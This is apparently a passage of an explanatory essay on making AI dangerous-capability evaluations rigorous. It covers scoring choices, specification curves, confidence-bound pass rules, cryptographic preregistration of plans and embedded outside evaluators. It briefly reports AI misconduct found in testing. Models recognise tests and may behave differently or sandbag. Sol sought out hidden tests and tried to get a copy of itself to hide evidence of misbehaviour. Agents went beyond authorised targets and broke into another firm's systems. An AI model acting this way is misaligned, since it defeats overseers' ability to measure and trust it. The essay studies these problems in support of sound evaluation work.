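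Smaller scoring decisions had large effects too. Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before it answers, and scoring the last letter it mentioned instead of an earlier one raised its measured accuracy on the bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment, the scoring program wrongly counted the word "I" as a multiple-choice answer, which helped produce a 48-point gap between two scaffolds. The gap shrank to 15 points when Gringras corrected the error.

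Some of the largest changes were not visible in the averages. With map-reduce, the pooled sycophancy score rose by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. AISI has seen similar variation between areas of cybersecurity, and warns that a low score in one area does not show how much a model could help in another. A developer that averages across areas could miss the one in which its model is dangerous.

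Gringras's own study shows how hard it is to keep to a plan. He discovered that the questions he had registered as a sycophancy test asked for facts about AI, so he added a real sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. He also added a sixth model and changed the main statistical method, and a configuration error gave the scaffolds half the planned output limit. A follow-up experiment reused questions from the main study, although the plan called for new ones. He disclosed these changes, unlike most of the psychologists whose plans Claesen and colleagues checked.

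Gringras also built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. The software could give Opus an advantage that is hard to see, for instance by phrasing prompts in a style that suits it. When he left Opus out, the loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. He thinks someone else should repeat the study with software built using a different model.

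### Specification curves

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. A researcher can run every reasonable specification and show all the results instead of defending just one. A specification curve plots these results from lowest to highest, above a grid that marks the choices behind each point. If all the points lie on the same side of the threshold, the choices made no difference to the verdict. If the curve crosses the threshold, the grid helps readers see which choices are responsible.

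Gringras listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom before collecting data. His primary curve varies three of them:

- which benchmarks to include (all four, or all but one of two named benchmarks);
- which models to include (all six, or all but one of two named models);
- whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or leave them out.

These choices give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by a statistically significant amount in all 18. A wider exploratory analysis varied nine choices across 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in 249 of those 256, and the reduction was statistically significant in 233.

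The result for the multi-agent scaffold, in which a second call criticises the first answer, varied much more with the choice of analysis. The scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement. A researcher could have published either result using a respectable analysis.

A specification curve covers only the choices its maker thinks to vary. Gringras had planned between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications, and even his wider curve leaves most of the 29 choices fixed. It did not reveal the error with the word "I", which he found by reading the raw answers. Even with a curve, a developer needs a rule for what to do when specifications give conflicting results, and it can write that rule into the evaluation plan.

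### The result that decides

A developer may have a dozen results that support different conclusions, and it has to say which one it will base its conclusion on. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI cited 99.9% as evidence that the model had reached the limit of ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models. A developer that wanted to play down the same model could have cited 62.7%.

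Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports stated concretely which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion about its model. AISI hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold. Its testing began with quick automated tests and moved on to expert testing if they gave concerning or surprising results. Reassuring results from the quick tests were therefore decisive, although AISI said it did not yet know how well those tests predict the results of the slower ones.

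### How the readings combine

Choosing the most reassuring of several interpretations raises the risk of clearing a dangerous model. If five independent interpretations each have a 10% chance of wrongly placing the model below the threshold, there is a 41% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9⁵).

In practice, readings are correlated because they usually share the same model, tasks and answers. If the testers failed to elicit an ability from the model, a different grader or average will not reveal it. In the extreme case, where all five readings are always right or wrong together, picking the most reassuring one adds nothing to the original 10%.

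An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that poor elicitation spoils the whole test, so that every reading wrongly clears the model. Otherwise, the readings err independently, and each reading's total error rate, including the chance of a spoiled test, is 10%. The chance that at least one reading wrongly clears the model is then about 28%.

When the readings are correlated, a developer has less room to choose a convenient one, but agreement among them is also much less reassuring. Five independent readings would all wrongly clear a dangerous model only once in 100,000 tests, compared with about once in 20 in the intermediate case. A developer that reports five reassuring analyses of one set of answers may therefore have little more evidence than a developer that reports a single analysis.

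Acting on the most alarming reading of a result would guard against a developer choosing a convenient one, but it would also increase false alarms. If each of five independent readings has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the developer will restrict 41% of its safe models.

### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Gringras cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for evidence that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from other settings. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

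A model that recognizes it is being tested can skew the result in either direction. It might hide an ability or behave unusually well because it expects to be watched, which would make it look safer. It might also work out how it is scored and exploit that, as Sol did when it sought out the hidden tests. A tester who counted that as success would overstate the model's ability.

Testers then have to decide what to do with the affected runs, much as METR did with cheating. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 14 of 200 runs, and in 60 of the other runs it writes in its reasoning that this is probably a test. The misconduct rate is 7% if testers count every run, 10% if they leave out the 60, and 37% if they treat all 60 as failures because nobody knows what the model would have done without suspecting a test. The count of 60 is also uncertain, because a model may recognise a test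 without writing that down.

METR's report on Sol shows how much the interpretation of a result can vary. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

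OpenAI built a new evaluation after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In September, OpenAI reported that Sol had done so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI presents this as a sign that Astra is better aligned with its users' intentions. That may be right, but a model that had learned to recognise this sort of test could get the same score.

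Testers can decide in advance how to count runs in which the model mentions the test, but this won't establish whether the model's good behavior in the tests is sincere. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot settle this, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so.

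## Writing an evaluation plan with a pass criterion

Testers can close most of the choices described above by writing an evaluation plan before the first scored run. A plan that leads to a verdict has to cover who might do harm and how, which ability would let them do it, which tasks stand in for that ability, how much margin to leave, how hard to push the model, how many tasks to run, which scores count as a pass, how to treat a score that settles nothing, who decides, and what happens next. Take an imaginary developer that is worried about cyberattacks. (Its figures are illustrative.)

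### From a threat to a trigger value

The plan starts with a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm, by what route, and what stops them at present. Evaluators often skip this step. Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, that many evaluators begin with what to measure and never properly state what the measurement is for. The imaginary developer fears that a small gang with ordinary computing skills will hold a group of hospitals to ransom. Security specialists tell it that such gangs can usually get into one machine but seldom know how to get from there to the servers that matter. The developer therefore sets the capability threshold at the point where the model can take people with ordinary skills from one machine to control of a defended network.

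Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, testers next look for indicator tasks, which any model with the dangerous ability could do. If the model can't do them even after serious effort, it very likely lacks the ability. Success is weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because a real attack may need other skills too. The developer builds 200 simulated networks and counts how many the model takes over.

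A program can score these tasks automatically and cheaply. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It advises checking automatic scores against human judgement on a sample.

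The developer now needs a trigger value. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural reference point, on the assumption that the risk becomes unacceptable only as abilities approach expert level. If professional security testers gain control of 65% of the simulated networks in the time allowed, the developer treats 65% as the level where the danger begins and sets its trigger at 50%, a safety margin of 15 percentage points. METR's template has developers publish both kinds of number, the score below which they feel confident that the model is not dangerous and the score they would expect from a dangerous model. Readers can then see the margin and argue about its size.

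The margin has to allow for any shortfall in elicitation. The Forum advises testers to match the effort a realistic attacker would make, and to leave room for techniques that outsiders discover after release. The developer's plan gives four engineers three weeks with a version of the model that does not refuse, the tools a gang could buy, and 40 practice networks that do not count towards the score. They then freeze the setup. The International Network recommends logging every change made during this work, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

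### Why a low score is not enough

Suppose the model takes over 40% of the networks. Whether that clears it depends on what the developer has to prove.

An ordinary significance test would be as poor a guide here as in the novice study, because it would clear the model unless its score was too far above 50% to be easily explained by chance. With only 20 tasks, a model would need 14 successes to count as dangerous. A model with a true success rate of 60% would get fewer than 14 successes 75% of the time, so a score below 14 would not show that the danger was absent.

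Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new treatment is as good as an old one, because a small trial will usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists. They solve it with a non-inferiority trial, in which they fix beforehand the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and the new treatment succeeds only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. An equivalence test has a limit on each side, for cases where too much would be as bad as too little, such as a generic drug that should deliver the same dose as the original. A developer needs only the upper limit, because a model that scores far below the trigger value on a test of breaking into networks is no cause for concern.

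The pass criterion is therefore that the upper confidence bound on the model's success rate must lie below the trigger value. The developer uses a one-sided 95% bound, a figure that will lie above the true rate in about 95% of tests. A common formula for it is Wilson's, where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.645:

upper bound = [p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

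With 20 successes in 50 tasks, the upper bound is about 52%, and the model does not pass. With 80 successes in 200 tasks, it is about 46%, and the model passes. Both scores are 40%, but the smaller test does not rule out a true rate above 50%. For a trigger of 50%, the model passes if its observed rate is below 0.5 − 0.82/√n, where n is the number of tasks.

### How many tasks to run

A model with a true rate of 40% will not score exactly 40% every time. Before the test, the developer can use a power analysis to calculate how often such a model would pass. The table compares two rules with a trigger of 50%. Under the strict rule, a model passes only if the upper bound is below the trigger. Under the lax rule, it passes unless the lower bound is above the trigger.

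| Tasks | Highest score that passes the strict rule | Strict rule clears a model with a true rate of 40% | Lax rule clears a model with a true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 (30%) | 25% | 75% |
| 50 | 19 (38%) | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 41 (41%) | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 88 (44%) | 89% | 11% |
| 400 | 183 (46%) | 99% | 1% |

The pass rule determines who bears the risk of a test that is too small. With 50 tasks, an acceptable model fails under the strict rule more than half the time, and the developer bears that risk. The lax rule shifts the risk to the public, because a model well above the trigger passes the same test more often than not. Developers therefore gain from running fewer tasks under the lax rule, while the strict rule gives them a commercial reason to pay for more.

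The incentive works less well if an outside evaluator runs the test. The International Network notes that outside evaluators are often short of resources, and it treats the value of cheaper, smaller versions of evaluations as an open question. If the evaluator can afford only 50 tasks, the strict rule penalises the developer for the evaluator's budget. The developer could reasonably offer to pay for the other 150, provided the evaluator still chose them.

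The strict rule also keeps people from using some useful models that were safe enough to release. This happens mainly with models near the trigger. A model with a true rate of 20% would pass about 91% of the time with 20 tasks. A model at 40% would need about 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing, and one at 45% would need about 620. A developer can therefore start with a small test for a model it expects to be far below the trigger and save the larger test for a model that might be close.

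Studies with human volunteers are harder to enlarge. In the earlier biological-weapons example, with 100 novices in each group and a trigger of 10 percentage points, a model that gave no help would pass the strict rule only about 55% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 200 novices in each group. A developer that can't recruit that many can either accept that it will probably treat some harmless models as dangerous, or choose a higher trigger and defend that choice before the study.

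A test of adequate size makes it unlikely that a dangerous model will pass by luck. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% passes the strict rule about 6% of the time with 50 tasks and 5% with 200. A model at the danger level of 65% would pass a 50-task test only about once in 10,000 tries. Adding tasks does not make up for poor elicitation, however. If the engineers elicit a score 15 points lower than an attacker would, a model at the danger level performs like one at 50% and passes about 5% of the time even with 200 tasks. A developer that doubts its elicitation therefore needs a wider margin.

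### When the tasks resemble each other

All these figures assume independent tasks, meaning that, given the model's overall success rate, succeeding on one task doesn't change its chance of succeeding on another. Tasks in real test sets are rarely independent. If the developer made its 200 networks by varying each of 20 designs ten times, a model that knows how to attack one design will probably take over most of its ten versions.

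Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula. If tasks come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then n tasks carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and ρ of one third, the divisor is 4, so the 200 tasks carry as much information as 50 independent ones. The upper bound for a score of 40% is then about 52% again, so the model no longer passes.

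If the developer overlooks the grouping and keeps 88 successes as its pass mark, a model with a true rate of 50% will pass about one time in five, not one in 20. Testers make the same error when they run 50 tasks four times each and treat the results as 200 independent ones. Repeated runs measure how consistent the model is on those 50 tasks but provide little information about other tasks.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate family of statistical models, which analyse variation in scores explicitly, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published the work, illustrated the statistical models with 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks and says that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The developer has to choose the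 method for a pass criterion in advance, because a method that allows for grouping and one that ignores it can produce opposite results from the same 80 successes.

### From the result to an action

With 200 independent tasks there are three possible verdicts, and the developer attaches an action to each.

| Successes out of 200 | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 88 | Below the trigger | Release with ordinary safeguards and retest on schedule |
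| 89 to 111 | Inconclusive | Apply the stronger safeguards, then run a fuller simulation of the attack |
| 112 to 200 | Above the trigger | Apply the stronger safeguards, and do not release or train further until they work |

The middle row has the most influence on how strict the plan is. If the developer leaves that row blank, it will have to decide what an inconclusive score means after seeing the score, with a release date approaching. Under the default in METR's template, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability adds the safeguards the ability would require or halts development and deployment until it can. In the example, an inconclusive score has almost the same consequences for the developer as a bad one. The developer can still avoid those consequences by passing the fuller simulation, if it writes the pass criterion for that simulation now.

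Running the test again after a failure makes a model more likely to pass by chance. A model with a true rate of 50% passes a single 200-task test about 5% of the time, but it passes at least one of two separate tests nearly 10% of the time. The developer can allow a second attempt if it commits in advance to using a 97.5% bound for both tests, which lowers the highest passing score from 88 to 86.

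The plan must also name the people who apply the rule. In METR's template, an internal committee and an outside organisation make the final decision on which abilities the developer can rule out, and one named person is responsible for a good-faith effort at elicitation. The Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. Since the total determines the verdict, the people applying the rule mostly judge whether the test was sound, for example whether a network crashed or the model found a leaked answer. They should make those judgements without knowing whether each one raises or lowers the total.

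An action also needs a deadline. METR's template gives a developer four weeks from the start of its evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. If the developer has not done so by then, it halts frontier development until it can. Without a deadline, a developer could keep an evaluation "in progress" while staff kept training and using the model.

### A model that is still improving

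A single test describes one version of a model, and developers keep changing their models. Under METR's template, developers repeat the full evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. They also repeat it at least every six months, because new tools and prompts can raise a model's abilities without further training.

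How well a fourfold interval in effective compute between tests works depends on how fast scores rise. Suppose the developer's previous model took over 25% of the networks and the current one, with four times the effective compute, takes over 40%. If every fourfold increase adds 15 points, the next model will reach the 50% trigger after about 2.5 times as much compute and will be at about 55% when the next test is due. The developer should plan to test again at twice the compute, when it expects the true rate to be about 47.5%. A model with that rate would pass a 200-task test only about 18% of the time. A developer whose current model passes comfortably may be one training run away from needing the stronger safeguards, so it should start building them now.

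The developer can also write down its forecast before training starts. For the model at twice the compute, it might predict a score between 42% and 53% and commit to stopping training and running the full evaluation early if any checkpoint scores above 53%. METR's template requires a forecast before a larger training run. The developer has to argue from test results and scaling laws (formulas relating performance to training compute) that the new model will not cross a threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards, and an outside party has to approve the argument.

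The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious about projections of future abilities, which it says should be treated "as indicative only". The Forum is probably right about abilities that might appear suddenly. The straight line from 25% to 40% rests on two points, and a developer that relied on it alone could train past the trigger without noticing. But the forecast is still useful as a reason to test sooner. The Forum reports that many developers specify in advance a rise in performance or a period of time that will prompt a fuller assessment, however far from danger the model seems.

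A forecast also helps when the score is unexpectedly low, a result the developer has little incentive to question. If the developer predicted 42% to 53% and the model scores 30%, either the forecast or the test was flawed. The engineers may have failed to elicit the model's full capability, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. A plan can require the same investigation for a score below the predicted range as for one above it.

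Repeated testing can also introduce errors. A model whose true rate stays at 40% has about a 44% chance of failing at least one of five separate 200-task tests. Reusing the same tasks would make the results more consistent, but the engineers would gradually tune their methods to those tasks, and the answers might leak into the training data. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding at the start which tests will track progress during development and which the evaluators will reserve for the finished model.

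### What the existing templates settle

Developers can also use a draft US government guide that covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, run the test and report the results. NIST announced the guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026.

| Template | What it settles | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pre-frontier framework | Example benchmarks, a rule that the model must score below the limit on every one, a default when a danger cannot be ruled out, a retesting schedule | The limits themselves, the number of tasks, any allowance for chance |
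| PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues | The order of work, analysis chosen before data collection, success criteria that include uncertainty | What the result means for release |
| NIST's draft | Practices for stating the purpose, documenting the test and reporting uncertainty | The trigger value and the action |
| The Frontier Model Forum's report | Kinds of assessment, ways to derive a trigger, advice on elicitation | Every number, and whether to report uncertainty at all |

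The model that scored 40% on 50 tasks passes under METR's template, because the developer compares plain scores and 40% is below the 50% threshold. A developer following the NIST draft would also report the uncertainty, since the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*), but would still have to decide whether an upper bound of 52% was acceptable. Under PREP-Eval, the verdict depends on the success criterion the developer wrote down. The Forum says only that assessment results "may include" error margins.

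METR's template is the only one of the four that connects a score to a halt in training, and a developer could easily add the missing statistics by writing a number of tasks and a confidence level beside each blank. Filling in the blanks is harder than it looks. For BioLP-Bench, a test of biology laboratory protocols, the template gives reference scores of 38.4% for the average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for GPT-4o. A developer that set its limit at 30% would need about 500 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true score of 25% was below the limit.

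The reference scores also come from different procedures. On a second biology test, o1-preview's 73.1% is based on its most common answer in 32 attempts, while o1's 33% on BioLP-Bench comes from single attempts. Both models had their safety measures in place, which may have lowered their scores. The reference models date from 2024, so a developer adopting the template now would want newer ones, tested the same way as its own model.

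PREP-Eval has six phases, and evaluators register their plan at the end of the third, before they collect data. They may depart from the plan later if they explain why. Evaluators could write the strict rule into the protocol's success criteria unchanged. But Carro and colleagues deliberately do not cover how to turn results into deployment decisions because, they say, an acceptable error rate depends on the use. They also say that the protocol may not fit everything a large laboratory has to do for a frontier model. They tried it on five finished studies and an imaginary one, none of which tests for a dangerous ability. These trials show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but nobody has yet tested whether the forms change what evaluators conclude.

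The government guides are narrower. NIST's draft covers only automated benchmarks. The International Network's July 2026 guide, which builds on that draft, excludes studies of human volunteers, tests of a model's safeguards and the interpretation of results. The strongest evidence about a biological threat comes from people working in a laboratory, so a developer assessing one would need other guidance for most of its plan.

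*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, points out that an average score can hide a model that rarely fails but fails disastrously. The researchers run every task five times and want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also favour thresholds that inform deployment decisions. They are concerned about models failing at tasks, whereas a developer testing for danger is concerned about models succeeding at harmful ones, but an average can hide rare successes too. A developer that expects attackers to make five attempts should base its trigger on whether the model succeeds at least once in five.

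Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines, and the time before a release can be that short. But most of the imaginary developer's plan depends on the gang and the hospitals, and very little of it depends on the model. The developer could have written the threat model, built the networks, measured the professionals and fixed the trigger months before the model existed, leaving only the elicitation and the scored run for the final weeks.

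## Recording the plan so that outsiders can check it

If the imaginary developer keeps its plan private, outsiders who first see the 50% trigger in the results can't tell whether the developer chose it before or after the model scored 40%. According to a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where people pitch projects to donors, this is usual in AI evaluation because the threshold and the score appear in the same document, with nothing to show which came first. Most developers may be honest about the order, but readers can't confirm that from the report.

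### Four kinds of record

The weakest record is a dated file on the developer's own computers. It stops staff from misremembering what they agreed, and a court could demand it later. But the developer controls both the file and its timestamp, so it could replace the plan without anyone outside noticing.

A public registry, like those used for medical trials, keeps a dated copy of the plan that the developer does not control. Outsiders can read the plan before the test, while the developer can still fix a trigger that is too high, but attackers can read it too.

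The developer can instead give the plan to an auditor or a government body such as AISI, which records the date, keeps the text confidential and later compares it with the results. The public then has to trust the recipient, but the recipient, unlike an archive, can question the developer about the plan.

A published cryptographic hash of the plan gives the strongest proof of its date, because nobody has to trust the developer or an auditor about what the plan said. The hash doesn't help outsiders judge the plan until the developer reveals the text, so a developer may want to use an auditor as well.

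### How a hash works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The letters "abc" always give a fingerprint beginning ba7816bf, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its fingerprint or to find two texts that share one. A developer would use it as follows:

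1. It finishes the plan, P, and generates a long random string, r.
2. It joins the two and computes the fingerprint, h = SHA-256(r + P).
3. It publishes h before the test and keeps r and P secret.
4. It publishes r and P along with the results.
5. Anyone can join r and P, compute the fingerprint again and compare it with h.

If the developer has changed even a comma in the plan, the fingerprints will not match. To cheat, it would have to prepare two plans with the same fingerprint. That would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten trillion years on a computer making a billion billion attempts a second.

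The random string r keeps outsiders from guessing the plan. If the developer used a public template and kept only the trigger secret, then without r anyone could fill in the template with each whole number from 0% to 100% and see which of the 101 versions matches the published fingerprint.

A fingerprint doesn't show when it was made, so the developer has to publish it somewhere that doesn't let the developer backdate it. The developer can ask an independent timestamping service to sign the fingerprint with the time, or enter it in a public log. With PRML, the project in the Manifund appeal, an evaluator puts nine fields of the plan into a standard file, hashes the file and obtains a timestamp. A free program later checks the result against the file.

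### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A match between a plan and its published fingerprint proves that the plan existed by the publication date, but not that it was the only plan. A developer could hash five plans, with triggers of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and reveal only one that the model passes. Readers can catch this if the developer posts every fingerprint on one public list and promises to reveal all the plans by a set date. They would then see five plans for one test, or a fingerprint whose plan was never revealed.

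The developer could also pilot the test on an early checkpoint, find that the model scores 38%, and only then set the trigger at 50%.

PRML cannot yet tie a plan to evidence from the run that followed, as the Manifund appeal concedes. The appeal's claim that PRML "proves the bar was locked first" is therefore too strong. A developer could run the test on Monday, hash the plan on Tuesday and report that it ran the test on Wednesday. Outsiders need dated logs of the run, or a witness, to rule that out.

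A hash also doesn't stop a developer from setting the trigger at 95%, and critics won't see that number until after the test, when the model may already be on sale.

### Plans that a developer cannot publish in full

A hash only delays publication, and some tests should never become public. Questions about weapons could help an attacker. Questions posted online can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then answer from memory or learn to recognise the test.

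*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, suggests that a developer leave hazardous details out of its report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. A similar approach would work for plans. The developer could publish two fingerprints, one covering the pass criterion and the rules for dropping faulty tasks, and the other covering the questions. It would later reveal the contents of the first to everyone and the contents of the second only to the institute.

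The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to keep the pass criterion itself secret. An attacker learns almost nothing from the fact that a model passes only if it takes over at most 88 of 200 simulated networks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside auditors deep, secure access to a company's confidential information, including training processes and staff interviews, which would equip them to check a recorded plan. According to the Manifund appeal, the paper also recommends preregistering evaluation protocols. Brundage and colleagues go further than registration by proposing that auditors be able to set the criteria themselves instead of checking the company's, which would prevent the company from fitting the criteria to its results.

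Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. An auditor today could therefore confirm the date and text of a sealed plan, but would probably have to take the company's word that no pilot run came before it.

### How often evaluators register their plans

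Registration seems to be very rare, although the most striking figure is uncertain. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The Manifund appeal reports that the tool's preregistration field is filled in for 0.0% of those benchmarks, but that figure is not among the paper's three headline findings. Those findings include a different 0.0%, the rate at which developers fully reported the settings needed to repeat a result. Outside evaluators did so 16.6% of the time in the same cases.

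Even if the preregistration figure is right, an empty field is weak evidence that no plan was registered. The tool draws on material that is already public, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately left commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, so it may have missed some registered plans. Their other findings are still discouraging. The median benchmark has about 11% of the documentation they looked for, and 98% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party.

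PRML's creator also read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the decision rule in three of them, and only one stated a numerical threshold. This count comes from one person, who has a product to promote. An assurance firm reasonably objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If other firms do the same, setting criteria in advance is more common than it appears from the public record, but outsiders still can't check those criteria.

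### Comparing the plan with the report

Outsiders can detect a deviation only if the final report is as detailed as the plan. If the plan lists 200 networks and the report gives only a score of 40%, outsiders can't tell whether the developer dropped 15 of them. A report that follows STREAM gives the number of test items, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods. It also states which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion, whether the developer registered these in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a poorly designed test could still meet all of its criteria.

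Reed and colleagues compared the three 2025 reports with STREAM. For 16 of the 23 criteria they summarise, at least one report partly met the criterion. No report met the other seven, which included stating what would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but not how it would combine the results, while OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers were not ignoring it.

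The virology test in OpenAI's o3 report shows why a reader needs the plan as well. The test's makers recommended a harder format than the one OpenAI used, but only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't deviating from their recommendation. Without an earlier plan from OpenAI, though, a reader can't tell whether the company chose the easier format before or after it saw the scores.

Reed and colleagues ask developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. They would not make it binding, because the science is young and developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. A developer could still change its mind, but it would have to do so in public. In the PRML appeal, for example, the author promised to stop seeking money if the project failed a test of adoption by 1 December 2026, then moved the deadline to 1 February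 2027 and added further ways to pass. The page gives both versions, so readers can see that the test became easier.

### Embedded evaluators as witnesses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees so that they could verify, among other things, that the company keeps its commitments. OpenAI promised something similar. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a team from METR had started work at Anthropic by mid-October.

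METR's six-person team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may redact a few categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, which does narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

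People inside the company could find out what a hash does not reveal. They could search the logs for pilot runs, ask to see discarded drafts and talk to the engineers who proposed the trigger. To do this well, they would need the plan before the test.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but witnessing a plan is a much smaller job. METR's independence is harder to establish. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and Anthropic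 granted this access voluntarily.

In an earlier project, separate from the embedded team's work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others speed up AI development too.

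METR could still disclose the redactions and disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A statement about a plan should need less redaction than either of these documents, since a competitor would learn little from a date, a trigger and a list of earlier runs.

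### The training run that Anthropic delayed

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision.

A critic on the technology blog techtrenches.dev complained that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. It does not seem to have answered this complaint directly.

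The critic partly answers this by quoting the document that Anthropic filed with US regulators before selling shares. In it, on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there carries legal risk, so the critic believes that Anthropic did delay something. But the passage the critic quotes does not give the original date.

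Anthropic could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of its training schedule in the summer and revealed the schedule in November. That would have proved that the schedule already included the November date in the summer, though not that anyone expected to meet it. METR may be able to offer a better check. Anthropic says training information is too commercially sensitive to publish and gives that as a reason for showing it to evaluators instead. If METR's team saw the old schedule, it could confirm the date in one sentence.

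The critic also points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to start. METR could check that decision only if Anthropic had written down its standard before finishing the work.

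## Thresholds worded too loosely to be crossed

A published fingerprint can prove that a developer wrote its threshold before the test, but that achieves little if the wording allows either verdict. A developer that promises to act once its model gives attackers "significant" help can look at almost any score and decide that the help was not significant.

A threshold is too vague if nobody can name, in advance, a result that would count as crossing it, because then no result will oblige the developer to act. It is also too vague if two independent assessors with the same evidence would disagree about whether it had been crossed. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes similar advice from the UK government, which in 2023 advised developers to define thresholds through "specific, testable observations" on which multiple observers would agree.

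A developer could run the second step as an experiment. It would write 20 imaginary test reports, most with results near the threshold, and have two people judge separately whether each one crosses it. Suppose they agree on 14. If each person says that half the reports cross the threshold, they would agree on about 10 by chance, so they reached 4 of the 10 possible agreements beyond chance. This ratio, 0.4, is called Cohen's kappa. A value near 1 would mean that the verdict hardly depends on who is judging.

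A threshold can pass both steps and still be set at the wrong level. In the earlier cyberattack example, the danger begins when a model takes over 65% of the simulated networks. A threshold of 95% would be too high, even though any two assessors could agree on whether a model had reached it.

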